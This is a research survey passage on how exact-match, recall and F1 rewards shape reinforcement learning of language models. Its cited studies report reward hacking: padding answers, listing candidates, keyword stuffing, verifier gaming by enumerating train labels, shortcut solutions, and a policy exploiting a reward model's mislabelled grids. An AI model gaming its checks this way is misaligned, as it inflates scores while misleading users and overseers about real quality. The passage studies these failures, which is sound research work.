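*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of exact match (EM) with other string rewards. The team trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer questions that require several facts, such as who was president of the United States when Citibank was founded. The model could search Wikipedia while it reasoned. The first stage of training rewarded it for searching and using the right format. The second, on 8,148 questions from the HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) datasets, rewarded the final answer.

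The second stage used either exact match (EM), cover exact match (CEM) or token F1 as the answer reward. Each column below shows how the model trained on one of these rewards scored on three test sets. One of the test sets, Bamboogle, supplied no training questions.

| Test set and score | EM reward | CEM reward | F1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, EM | 55.0 | 53.4 | 58.0 |
| HotpotQA, CEM | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
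| HotpotQA, F1 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| 2Wiki, EM | 29.0 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| 2Wiki, CEM | 29.0 | 59.2 | 63.6 |
| 2Wiki, F1 | 30.0 | 61.7 | 63.7 |
| Bamboogle, EM | 24.8 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| Bamboogle, CEM | 28.0 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| Bamboogle, F1 | 33.2 | 59.0 | 57.7 |
| Average CEM | 39.7 | 59.5 | 60.6 |

The model trained on EM did worst on average, and even on EM it did not score best on any dataset. It also wrote the shortest responses during training. These lengths include the reasoning, so the model reasoned less before answering as well as giving short answers. On 2Wiki its EM and CEM scores are identical, so whenever its answer contained the reference, it contained nothing else. It had learned the expected form, but it found the right answer only about half as often as the other two models.

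Song and colleagues suggest that EM is too strict for open-ended questions. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, because the EM-trained model did almost as well as the others on HotpotQA, where the same rule applied. Its collapse on 2Wiki and Bamboogle looks more like a training run that went wrong. The table gives one result per reward, and the main set-up for this model had no KL penalty, so a repeat of the comparison might come out differently.

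The rewards also differed in scale: EM and CEM rewards were either +1 or −1, while F1 rewards ranged from 0 to 1. This could affect the small difference between CEM and F1, but not the large one between EM and CEM, which used the same scale. The −1 did not discourage guessing, because an abstention would receive the same reward as a wrong answer.

Goel and colleagues point to another way EM can hinder the training of a search model. If a model runs three perfect searches but then makes a mistake in its final answer, the whole response gets 0, and training makes the good searches less likely along with the mistake. Their reward averages EM with the share of the necessary documents the model found. It led to better results than EM alone, but they also changed several settings of the training algorithm, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement.

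### The cost of rejecting correct answers

EM rejects many correct answers, and *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such rejections in mathematics. The checker it studied, Prime Verifier, is more lenient than plain EM because it recognizes some equivalent formulas. Even so, 38.5% of the answers it rejected were correct, according to the paper's audit, mentioned earlier. Two LLM judges had to agree before an answer counted as correct, and the researchers found only one mistake when they checked 200 such answers by hand. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

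They then followed the errors through GRPO training. Early on, Prime Verifier found no correct response for about 50% of the prompts, while the LLM judges found none for 35%. About 15% of prompts therefore taught the policy nothing even though it had solved them at least once. By the end of training, Prime Verifier was still wrongly rejecting at least one response to 46.7% of the prompts for Qwen2.5-7B.

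This differs from the experiments of Egashira and colleagues, in which the checker rejected the same format every time and models soon learned to avoid it. In real data the format of the references varies, and a policy cannot predict whether the reference to a new problem is an interval, an inequality or a phrase.

To correct the errors, Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks every answer Prime Verifier rejects. It added about 6% to the cost of training. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training on 5,000 problems. For the last row, they used Prime Verifier with a different 5,000 problems whose answers are easy to check, such as plain numbers.

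| Training | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Verifier | 58.64% | 72.40% | 44.58% | 31.65% | 51.82% |
| Prime Verifier and TinyV | 68.68% | 73.40% | 43.37% | 32.40% | 54.46% |
| Prime Verifier, easy-to-check problems | 53.01% | 72.60% | 38.55% | 32.54% | 49.18% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that the researchers selected because their answers are hard to check. Without those problems, the average rises only from 49.5% to 49.7%. For a second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that average rises from 55.3% to 56.9%. Prime Verifier also graded the other three tests, so it may have missed some of the improvement there. Still, its false negatives seem to hurt the model mainly on the kind of problem the verifier misjudges.

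Developers often avoid false negatives by dropping problems that are hard to check, as in the last row. The model trained that way did worst on HardVerify-Math. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since half of the HardVerify problems come from the same collection as the training problems in the first two rows.

### Right answers reached the wrong way

A reward that checks only the end result gives the same score to every way of reaching it. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this with puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and the model has to find a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and tests whether it labels every train correctly, rather than comparing strings.

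A model can pass this checker by listing the answers ("train0 is eastbound, train1 is eastbound" and so on) instead of finding a rule. Some models did this, and others disguised the list as a rule, for instance by calling a train eastbound if it has one of several cars, each identified by its serial name.

To detect this, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and tested the same answer again. Renaming breaks a list of names but not a real rule about red cars. Out of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano gave 368 answers that passed only the first test, GPT-5 mini gave 83 at its highest reasoning effort and none at its lowest, and GPT-5 gave four. The models not trained with RLVR gave none. Neither did two of the three OLMo models trained with it, so RLVR does not always produce the habit. OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-5, so Helff and colleagues could only presume that it used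 RLVR.

Their training experiment is better evidence of a cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the original checker and the other with the renaming test. With the original checker, the reward and the score on the renaming test rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the renaming score levelled off, and by the end the gap between them was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming test as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one type of puzzle and a small model.

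EM is vulnerable to the same problem because it checks only the final string. Renaming works for the train puzzles because a correct rule does not depend on names, but it is harder to apply to factual questions, where the correct answer is often a name.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for similar shortcuts in leading models' solutions to science and mathematics problems. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to give it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby odd numbers until a set of six fitted. The answer was correct, but the model had skipped the number theory that the problem was meant to test. The researchers counted such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Depending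 on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers that received credit relied on shortcuts.

These rates are rough because they come from a panel of LLM judges that agreed with human experts on only 75% of 300 sampled solutions. The panel missed about 39% of the shortcuts that the experts found, and about a third of the solutions it flagged were ones the experts considered sound. The search for primes also may not be a fault, since it would satisfy anyone who only needed the primes. The audit examined finished models, so the idea that they learned these shortcuts from rewards for correct final answers is still a conjecture.

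One result does fit the argument about guessing. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the models never abstained under ordinary instructions. When Ren and colleagues told the models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to abstain, the models abstained 27.3% of the time. Accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%.

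### The case for exact match

The main argument for EM is that it rarely accepts a wrong answer if the answer can take only one form. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers. Rule-based checks can also be more stable during training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a policy learned to exploit a verifier fine-tuned for the task, and the reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers, which did not happen with the rule-based checker.

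Training on EM can also teach real skills. Search-R1, an earlier search model trained with an EM reward, was the baseline for Goel and colleagues. It scored 25.4% EM on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, compared with 1.5% for the same Qwen model without that training. Much of that gain could come from learning to answer in the expected style. But the share of necessary documents that the model found also rose, from 24.3% to 53.8%, and that share doesn't depend on how the answer is worded.

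All-or-nothing rewards can improve a model's memory for facts too, though here the choice of grader turns out to be crucial. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained models to answer factual questions directly, without searching or reasoning first. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training data. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average in relative terms, and supervised fine-tuning on the same data achieved much less. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, but an LLM judge made the decision. When the researchers replaced the judge with EM, most of the gain disappeared, as their results on Natural Questions show:

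| Model | Before training | EM reward | LLM-judge reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.15% | 32.12% | 46.39% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.79% | 24.15% | 36.91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.42% | 25.12% | 34.12% |

Training with exact match (EM) produced between 10% and 29% of the improvement that training with the judge did. The same judge also graded the tests, which could have favoured the models trained on it, but when people checked 200 of its verdicts, they found no wrong answer that it had accepted. Yang and colleagues attribute EM's smaller improvement to how rarely it gives a reward, since a correct answer worded differently from the reference receives nothing.

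Rare rewards matter a lot in this kind of training. Most of the gain came from better access to facts the models already held. After training, one or two attempts were often as good as 16 or 32 attempts before it. The most useful training questions were those that a model had failed in all 128 attempts beforehand. They made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain on average. At first, a model answers such questions correctly almost only by luck. If EM scoring then marks a correct answer wrong because of its wording, the model may not produce another for a long time.

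The same process could also make a model more likely to guess when it does not know the answer. Accuracy figures can't show this, because a wrong answer and an abstention both count as failures.

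## Why do models pad answers, stuff keywords and list several candidates?

Exact match (EM) pushes a policy towards a single short guess. Looser scores also give credit to an answer that contains the reference along with other text. Under some of them, a policy can raise its expected reward just by adding more text.

Padding is the simplest addition. It never lowers an answer's score on token recall or cover exact match (CEM), because any reference text already in the answer still counts.

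### When does a list beat a single answer?

Suppose a question asks which city hosted a conference, and the reference is one word. The policy gives Paris a 40% chance of being right, Rome 30% and Vienna 10%. It can name only Paris, or it can list its k most likely candidates, separated by commas. Let S_k be the sum of their probabilities. The list contains the reference with probability S_k, and when it does, recall is 1 and precision is 1/k. The expected scores are

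$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CEM}] = S_k, \qquad \mathbb{E}[F_1] = \frac{2}{k+1}\,S_k, \qquad S_k = p_1 + \dots + p_k$$

| Answer | EM | CEM or recall | F1 | Smaller of precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Paris, Rome | 0 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Paris, Rome, Vienna | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

EM gives no credit for a list when the reference is one word, but CEM and recall favour the longest list the policy can write. If a question asks for a month, naming all twelve earns full marks. Adding a second answer raises the expected CEM even when the policy is nearly sure of its first, as long as the second has some chance of being right.

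F1 falls in between. Two candidates beat one if

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(p_1+p_2) > p_1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p_2 > \tfrac{1}{2}p_1$$

Rome easily passes this test. In general, another candidate is worth adding if its probability exceeds S_k/(k+1), so Vienna would have needed more than 23%. The threshold falls as the score weights recall more heavily. With the weight β from the ROUGE-L formula, a second candidate raises the expected score if p₂/p₁ is above 1/(1 + β²), which is 50% at β = 1 and 20% at β = 2.

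The last column applies the rule from Google's translation reward, under which a list of k candidates scores 1/k if it includes the right one. The list's expected score is the average of the candidates' probabilities, which can't exceed the highest of them. A metric that gives more than 1/k will reward some lists, because when k candidates are equally likely, naming all of them is k times as likely to include the right one as naming only one. F1 gives 2/(k+1), which is above 1/k for every list of two or more.

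GRPO can change the result for F1 because it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half of a group answers "Paris" and the other half answers "Paris, Rome".

| Correct city | Share of such questions | F1 of "Paris" | F1 of "Paris, Rome" | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 40% | 1 | 0.67 | +1 and −1 |
| Rome | 30% | 0 | 0.67 | −1 and +1 |
| Another city | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The list has the higher average F1, but the single answer has the higher average advantage because it wins more often and GRPO discards the size of each win. This result depends on the single answers all naming Paris. If they instead name each city in proportion to the policy's confidence in it, the list does better. Under CEM, the two tie in the table's groups when the city is Paris, and the list wins when it is Rome.

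Token F1 also allows a hedge with a smaller penalty when the candidates share words. A policy that gives similar probabilities to Mary Shelley and Percy Shelley can answer "Mary Percy Shelley", which is neither person's name but scores 0.80 against either. "Mary Shelley" scores 1 if it is right and 0.50 if the reference is "Percy Shelley", so the merged name has a higher expected score than "Mary Shelley" whenever the probability of Mary is below 60%.

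### Padding, then listing, in a search model

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MASKSEARCH*, saw a model learn both habits. Their team at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab trains models to use a search engine, first by filling in blanks in Wikipedia passages and then by answering questions that need several facts. To choose a reward, they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Half of the reward was for using the right format and half was for the answer. They tried three versions of the answer reward:

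- token recall
- token recall minus a penalty for long answers
- a verdict of 0 or 1 from a larger Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, acting as a judge

With plain recall as the reward, the model filled its answers with irrelevant information, making them much longer, and the judge rated it well below the models trained on the other two rewards. The length penalty shortened the answers substantially, but Wu and colleagues observed that the model then used the remaining space to list candidate answers. The model trained on the judge's verdicts outperformed the other two by 34.71 and 19.48 points on the development set.

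Wu and colleagues do not label the two gaps, but they discuss plain recall first, so 34.71 is presumably the lead over plain recall and 19.48 the lead over the penalized version. The penalized model would then be about 15 points ahead of the plain one.

The penalty formula shows why listing survived. If the answer has n words and the reference has m, the answer reward is

$$R = \text{recall} - 0.2\,\min\!\Big(\max\big(\log_2\tfrac{n}{8m},\,0\big),\,4\Big)$$

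| Length of answer relative to reference | Penalty | Reward if the answer contains the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 times | 0 | 1.0 |
| 16 times | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 32 times | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 64 times | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 128 times or more | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The penalty starts only when the answer is eight times as long as the reference. For a two-word reference such as "Mary Shelley", the policy can list eight full names without penalty. Up to that limit, the reward is the same as plain recall, and the best strategy is to fill the space with the most likely candidates. Even at 128 times the reference's length, an answer that contains the reference gets a higher reward than a short wrong one, and beyond that length extra words add no further penalty.

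Padding probably came before listing because it was easier to discover. A chat model already tends to explain its answers, so the first samples would have varied in length, and longer ones tend to get higher recall. The training algorithm, DAPO, may also have encouraged padding. It weights every token in a group equally, so a long rewarded response contributes more to the update than a short one. It also omits the KL penalty, which would have kept the model closer to its original style.

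The size of the gaps should be read with some caution, because the Qwen judge that supplied the third reward also seems to have graded the comparison, which favours the model trained on it. In an example about the names of Barack Obama's children, the judge is instructed to reject an answer that includes both daughters' names among several others, but to accept one that gives the two names and adds that the speaker isn't sure. A padded or listed answer may therefore contain the right name and still fail, so the 34.71 points don't show how much worse the recall-trained model was at finding the answer. Wu and colleagues also don't report how often the penalized model listed candidates.

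They still used token recall to report their main results. This is less risky than it sounds, because they used the judge's verdicts as the training reward, so training did not reward their own models for inflating recall. But recall will still favour a model that simply writes longer answers than another.

Models trained with a recall reward have padded their output in other tasks too. The model that explained access decisions, described earlier, named irrelevant features when only recall counted, and the critique-writing models in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) produced too many critiques. But a loose reward doesn't always have this effect. R1-Searcher's CEM-trained model did nearly as well on average as its F1-trained one.

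Rewards other than word overlap can also encourage padding. *RLAR* (2026), which describes a system that picks a reward for each task, found that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs 30% longer than models partly trained on rule-based rewards. The rules in that comparison included checks of a final answer, and extra text can't raise the score on such a check. Whether a reward encourages padding depends more on how it treats extra text than on whether a rule or a model computes it.

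### Keyword stuffing

A list of candidates at least consists of possible answers, while keyword stuffing adds words that are likely to appear in the reference without using them to answer anything. If the reference is "Blue light scatters more than red light in the atmosphere," a stuffed answer might include "blue," "scatters" and "atmosphere" without saying how they are related.

| Answer | Token F1 |
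|---|---|
| Blue light scatters red light atmosphere | 0.80 |
| Red light scatters more than blue light in the atmosphere | 1.00 |
| Air deflects short wavelengths most strongly | 0 |

The first answer is a string of keywords, the second is false and the third is correct. Precision doesn't penalize the first answer, because every word in it appears in the reference. BLEU would give the first answer zero, since no run of four words matches, but it would also give the third answer zero.

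The clearest case from a training run comes from emotion recognition. *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a video clip, using any words. The training used GRPO without a KL penalty on 1,000 human-labelled clips. The reward grouped related words using emotion wheels, which are diagrams of similar emotions, and then compared the model's words with the human labels. This is looser than string matching because a synonym of the label also counts.

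The trained model produced long strings of emotion words. Lian and colleagues explain that repeating an emotion in different words does not affect the score, while each extra word might match a label that the model had missed. The long answers took more time to generate and were harder to read. The follow-up *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports the same behaviour.

This case falls between stuffing and listing. A person can feel several emotions at once, so a list is the expected answer, and its only fault is that it is too long. The model may also have found the exploit so readily because it already wrote lists of emotion words, and adding another word was a small step. A model that normally answers in sentences would have to abandon grammar to produce a string of keywords, which it rarely does by chance.

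*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports "keyword-driven reward inflation" in a model trained to write very long texts. The reward came from a learned model of writing quality, not from overlap with a reference. This reward model had a mild bias towards sophisticated-sounding words, which the policy could exploit. The policy also favoured stock openings such as "Early morning..." and repeated passages with small changes in wording that made the repetition harder to detect.

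Other well-known examples don't come from training. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that checks whether a one-sentence restaurant review uses the word "delicious" at least five times. An answer that just repeats the word passes. In the paper's second example, a company description must use "innovation" at least three times, and the answer does so while saying that the company's products break and its customers leave.

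Zhou and colleagues use these examples to illustrate the risk and to support grading with a list of criteria. They trained their models on such criteria and not on either keyword rule, so the examples show what the rules would accept, but not that a model would learn to produce it.

There is little evidence of keyword stuffing under a pure string-matching reward. The nearest case for ROUGE is a 2017 summarization model that Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE-L, whose summaries ended in fragments full of topical words. There appears to be no published case for METEOR, a translation metric that also matches word stems and synonyms. Developers may not report such failures, or may stop a run before they become obvious. Or stuffing may really be less common than padding, because it raises the reward only if the policy can predict the reference's words, which padding does not require.

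### Repairs and what they cost

#### Adding precision

F1 removes most of the reward for padding, but it still rewards listing two close candidates. Using the smaller of precision and recall instead removes the average gain from listing, but it also lowers the scores of correct answers that contain more than the reference. The full-sentence answer about *Pride and Prejudice*, scored against "1813", would drop from an F1 of 0.15 to 0.08. A policy trained this way will learn to drop explanations, even when users would want them.

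Precision alone rewards answers that are too short, which is why BLEU has a brevity penalty. A policy that gives similar probabilities to Mary Shelley and Percy Shelley can answer "Shelley" and get a precision of 1 whichever is correct.

#### Extracting one answer

When only the text between two answer tags is scored, explanations outside the tags don't affect the score, but the model can still pad the answer inside them. MaskSearch scored answers this way and instructed the model to write them "without detailed illustrations", but the model trained with a recall reward still padded them.

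Extraction works when the rule can pick out only one answer. The *Tulu 3* verifier for school mathematics takes the last number in a response, so writing "12, 15, 18" earns no more than writing "18". Names and phrases have no natural rule like this, so developers usually use exact match (EM) instead.

An extraction rule can also miss a correct answer because it is in the wrong place. *RLAR* reports that three models trained on learned rewards scored 0.00 on GSM8K. They had put their answers in the box that another dataset required instead of after the marker that GSM8K used, so these scores don't measure their arithmetic.

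#### Limiting length

A length limit can be a hard cap, a penalty subtracted from the reward, or a factor that multiplies the reward. A policy can still hedge within any of these limits. For example, the search-query rewriter in *CoRe* (2026) added clauses naming several possible intents while staying within its length cap.

Lian and colleagues tested three multiplying factors. If the reference has m emotion words and the answer has n, the factors for answers longer than the reference are

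$$P_1 = \frac{1}{n-m+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{\log m}{\log n}$$

The table below shows the value of each factor when the reference has three words. The last row gives the model's test score after training with that factor. Training without any factor gave a score of 68.39.

| Words in the answer | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
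| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| **Test score** | 67.44 | 67.79 | 68.05 |

All three length factors stopped the overlong answers but lowered the test score by 0.3 to 1 point. The strictest one, P₁, also made the reward deteriorate during training, so Lian and colleagues recommend the other two. The true loss may be smaller than these figures, because the test used the same kind of score as the reward but without the length factor, so the unpenalized model could still gain from its extra words. Even with the length factors, the models kept most of their gain over the earlier AffectGPT model, which had no reinforcement learning and scored 62.52.

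P₃ is sometimes stricter than the other two factors, although Lian and colleagues describe it as the loosest of the three. When the reference has only one word, log m is 0, so P₃ gives no credit to any longer answer. The other two factors would still give half credit to a two-word answer.

P₂ has a useful property if a developer applies it to token recall. For an answer longer than the reference,

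$$\text{recall} \times \frac{m}{n} = \frac{\text{shared words}}{m} \times \frac{m}{n} = \frac{\text{shared words}}{n} = \text{precision}$$

When the answer is shorter than the reference, the factor is 1 and the score equals recall. The score is thus the smaller of precision and recall at every length. MaskSearch's reward gave full credit to a list of eight candidates, which a length penalty of this kind would have reduced to 1/8.

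All these limits measure length against the reference, which assumes that the reference is the right length. If someone wrote a terse reference for a question that needs a paragraph, the penalty trains the policy to be terse too.

### Lists on request

Sometimes a list is the right answer. A doctor who suspects three illnesses should name all three, and a policy that assigns 40% probability to Paris and 30% to Rome would give a user more information by mentioning both than by stating one as fact. The problem under CEM is that the policy chooses how many candidates to give, and each additional one that might be correct raises its expected reward.

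Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, ask for the list explicitly. The prompt tells the model to give exactly K different answers, each in its own tags, and the reward counts how many are in the set of correct answers Y*:

$$R(A, Y^*) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in Y^*]$$

If only one answer is correct, the expected reward is S_K, as under CEM, but here K is fixed. The policy can't gain by adding a fourth city to a list of three, so it can raise the reward only by choosing better candidates. A response that repeats an answer gets no reward. Puri and colleagues also remove the division by the standard deviation from GRPO's advantages, so larger differences in reward still produce larger advantages.

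They trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on three kinds of task. Each DDXPlus question describes a patient's symptoms and has several acceptable diagnoses, and a program checks the model's answers against them by exact string match. A modified version of HotpotQA has one correct answer per question but omits some of the passages needed to find it. MBPP consists of short programming problems with unit tests. The table compares the new method with ordinary training for a single answer. To get three answers from the model trained the ordinary way, they either sampled it three times or prompted it for all three at once.

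| Task and measure | Single-answer training, three samples | Single-answer training, prompt for three | Multi-answer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, coverage | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| DDXPlus, top answer correct | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| DDXPlus, tokens per set | 1,191 | 695 | 677 |
| HotpotQA, coverage | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| HotpotQA, top answer correct | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| HotpotQA, tokens per set | 1,466 | 551 | 544 |
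| MBPP, coverage | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| MBPP, top answer correct | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| MBPP, tokens per set | 512 | 695 | 235 |

Coverage is meant to measure how many of the answers in a set are correct. The paper's formula defines it as a share, but the MBPP figures go above 1 and must be counts, so comparisons make sense only within a row. Even within its row, the first HotpotQA figure looks odd, because the table gives 0.17 for a set of three samples and 0.19 for a single answer. A set must include a correct answer at least as often as a randomly chosen member of it is correct. The comparison with the prompted model is safer and shows a 4-point gain from training.

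On DDXPlus, the accuracy of the model's first answer fell from 0.50 to 0.42. The single-answer model dropped by the same amount when the prompt asked it for three diagnoses, so the loss seems to come from the request for a list and not from the new reward. The drop matters if the user will act only on the first diagnosis. In one published case, the trained model suggests pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and tuberculosis for a patient who is coughing up blood. The reference list of nine conditions includes pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism, so the set scores 2 out of 3 even though its first answer is wrong.

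MBPP shows no such trade-off, since the first program was correct much more often after multi-answer training. But some of the variety in the sets is superficial. In an example that asks whether two numbers have the same number of digits, the first and third programs both convert the numbers to text and compare lengths, except that the third stores the text in variables first. The test for whether programs differ compares their syntax, so a policy can pass it by rewriting one solution.

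The choice of K matters too. In a separate test on 5,000 DDXPlus questions, coverage fell as K rose:

| K | Coverage | Correct diagnoses per set, if coverage is a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 3.1 |

The last column fits the paper's statement that longer sets contain more correct diagnoses. Longer sets also contain more wrong diagnoses, about 1.9 at K = 5 compared with 0.4 at K = 2. The reward ignores wrong diagnoses, so whoever sets K has to decide how many are acceptable.

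A list is more useful if it says how likely each item is. Puri and colleagues therefore trained a second version in which the model attaches a confidence q to each answer, and the reward subtracts the average squared error of these numbers:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in Y^*] \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(q_i - \mathbf{1}[a_i \in Y^*]\big)^2$$

The second term is smallest on average when each q equals the true chance that its answer is correct. Listing the most likely candidates is still the best strategy, because a more probable answer always gains more from the first term than it can lose through the second.

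The confidence reward worked well on DDXPlus. The gap between the model's stated confidence that its set contained a correct answer and how often it actually did averaged 0.02, compared with 0.13 without the reward. On the modified HotpotQA, the gap was 0.44 with the reward and 0.47 without it. The model's three answers included the correct one less than 30% of the time, but their confidences tended to add up to 1, which implies that one of the three must be right. The rules allowed a lower total and the reward favoured one, but the model rarely produced one, so training had little to reinforce.

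## What happens when word overlap gets into a reward model?

Word overlap can also affect a policy through a learned reward model. The reward model may have learned from labels produced by string matching, been rewarded during its own training for similarity to a human text, or picked up a preference for shared words.

### Labels made by matching answers

The *DeepSeekMath* project trained a reward model on answers that a rule had marked right or wrong. Developers use similar rules to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution and not just the final answer. Paying people to label steps is expensive, so a common substitute is Monte Carlo estimation. A language model continues the solution K times from a given step, and a program compares each final answer a_k with the reference a*. The step's label is either the share of matches (soft) or whether there was any match at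 all (hard):

$$\hat{y}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_k = a^*], \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\ \mathbf{1}[a_k = a^*]$$

One reference answer therefore determines the label of every step. If the reference is 1/3 and the continuations all end in 12/36, a strict string comparison fails every time, and every step of a correct solution is labeled wrong.

Hard labels also produce false positives, even with a perfect comparison. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model corrects the mistake in 10% of its continuations. With K = 8 continuations, the step has a 57% chance of being labelled correct. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a reward model trained on such labels learns how likely the continuing model is to reach the right answer, rather than whether the step is correct.

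Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these errors in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* by comparing hard labels with human labels for the same steps. The two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. They attribute the false positives to later self-correction and the false negatives to later mistakes. They did not count errors in the string comparison separately.

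They then trained three reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first used the raw labels from about a million steps. For the second, a language model discarded successes that came from correcting the step being labeled. The third also replaced labels during training when they differed sharply from its own predictions. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find mistakes in solutions, and its F1 combines accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions. The last column shows a larger Qwen model's accuracy when each reward model picked the best of the larger model's eight solutions.

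| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Filtered | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Filtered and revised | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Taking the larger model's most likely solution, without any reward model, gave 72.7%, which was better than choosing with the raw-label model. Even the best of the three barely beat a majority vote among the eight answers, at 75.8%. The raw-label model mostly failed by accepting mistakes. On grade-school problems it judged 92.7% of the correct solutions properly but only 33.2% of the faulty ones.

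A reward model can also turn a very rare labelling error into a general rule. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) showed this with Sudoku grids, which a program can check exactly. The researchers labelled 500 invalid grids "valid" in a set of a million examples. All 500 ended in 7, and no other example did. The reward model was 99.3% accurate on held-out examples, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried.

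Reinforcement learning then made this rare error common. About 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid, although the average reward rose above 0.8. A policy that imitated the positive examples, including the 500 bad ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

The errors did not average out, because they shared a feature that the reward model could learn and the policy could easily produce. The experiment is an extreme case because that feature identified the mislabelled grids perfectly. But answer checkers also make consistent errors, such as the off-by-one errors in Xin's audit.

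Process reward models have also given policies misleading rewards in reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites *Reward Under Attack* (2026), in which a policy trained against one of these models lost 43% of its gain in reward when its responses were rephrased, so much of the gain came from phrasing. Gupta and Joshi do not trace this to string-matched labels, so the result shows that step-level rewards can favour surface form, but not why they do.

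### Similarity to a human critique

Some reward models write a critique of two responses before choosing the better one. Developers often train them with GRPO and reward only the choice, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a January 2026 paper from Alibaba, found that even strong models often made the right choice after writing a flawed critique. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 44% of one 7-billion-parameter model's.

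The Alibaba team therefore added a reward for agreeing with a human critique of the same responses. A language model extracted the points in each critique and matched them. Using the human critique as the reference, the team then computed recall, precision and F1 over these points instead of over words.

Before training, the team tested these scores on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. Recall over all the points, with Gemini 2.5 Pro doing the matching, was the most accurate method, classifying 46 critiques correctly compared with 42 for F1 over the same points. But when recall was used as the reward, the model learned to write far too many critiques, for the same reason that recall favours lists of candidate answers. The training reward rose while benchmark results got worse.

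The team switched to F1, computed over the core points only. A correct choice received a reward of 1, plus a bonus if F1 was above 0.5, and a wrong choice received 0. They also trained a second model to predict this reward for examples that had no human critique. This worked for a while, but in longer runs the critique-writing model began to repeat the same critiques. Its responses became very long, and the critique reward rose while its choices got worse.

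The paper doesn't explain why F1 allowed this, but the matching model may have counted each repetition as another match. Suppose the human made two points, and the model makes one of them plus three irrelevant ones. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the model states the matching point four times and each copy counts, precision rises to 4/7 and F1 to 0.53, which is enough for the bonus. Alternatively, the model that predicted the reward may have overrated repetitive answers. In response, the team instructed the matching model to check for repeated arguments first.

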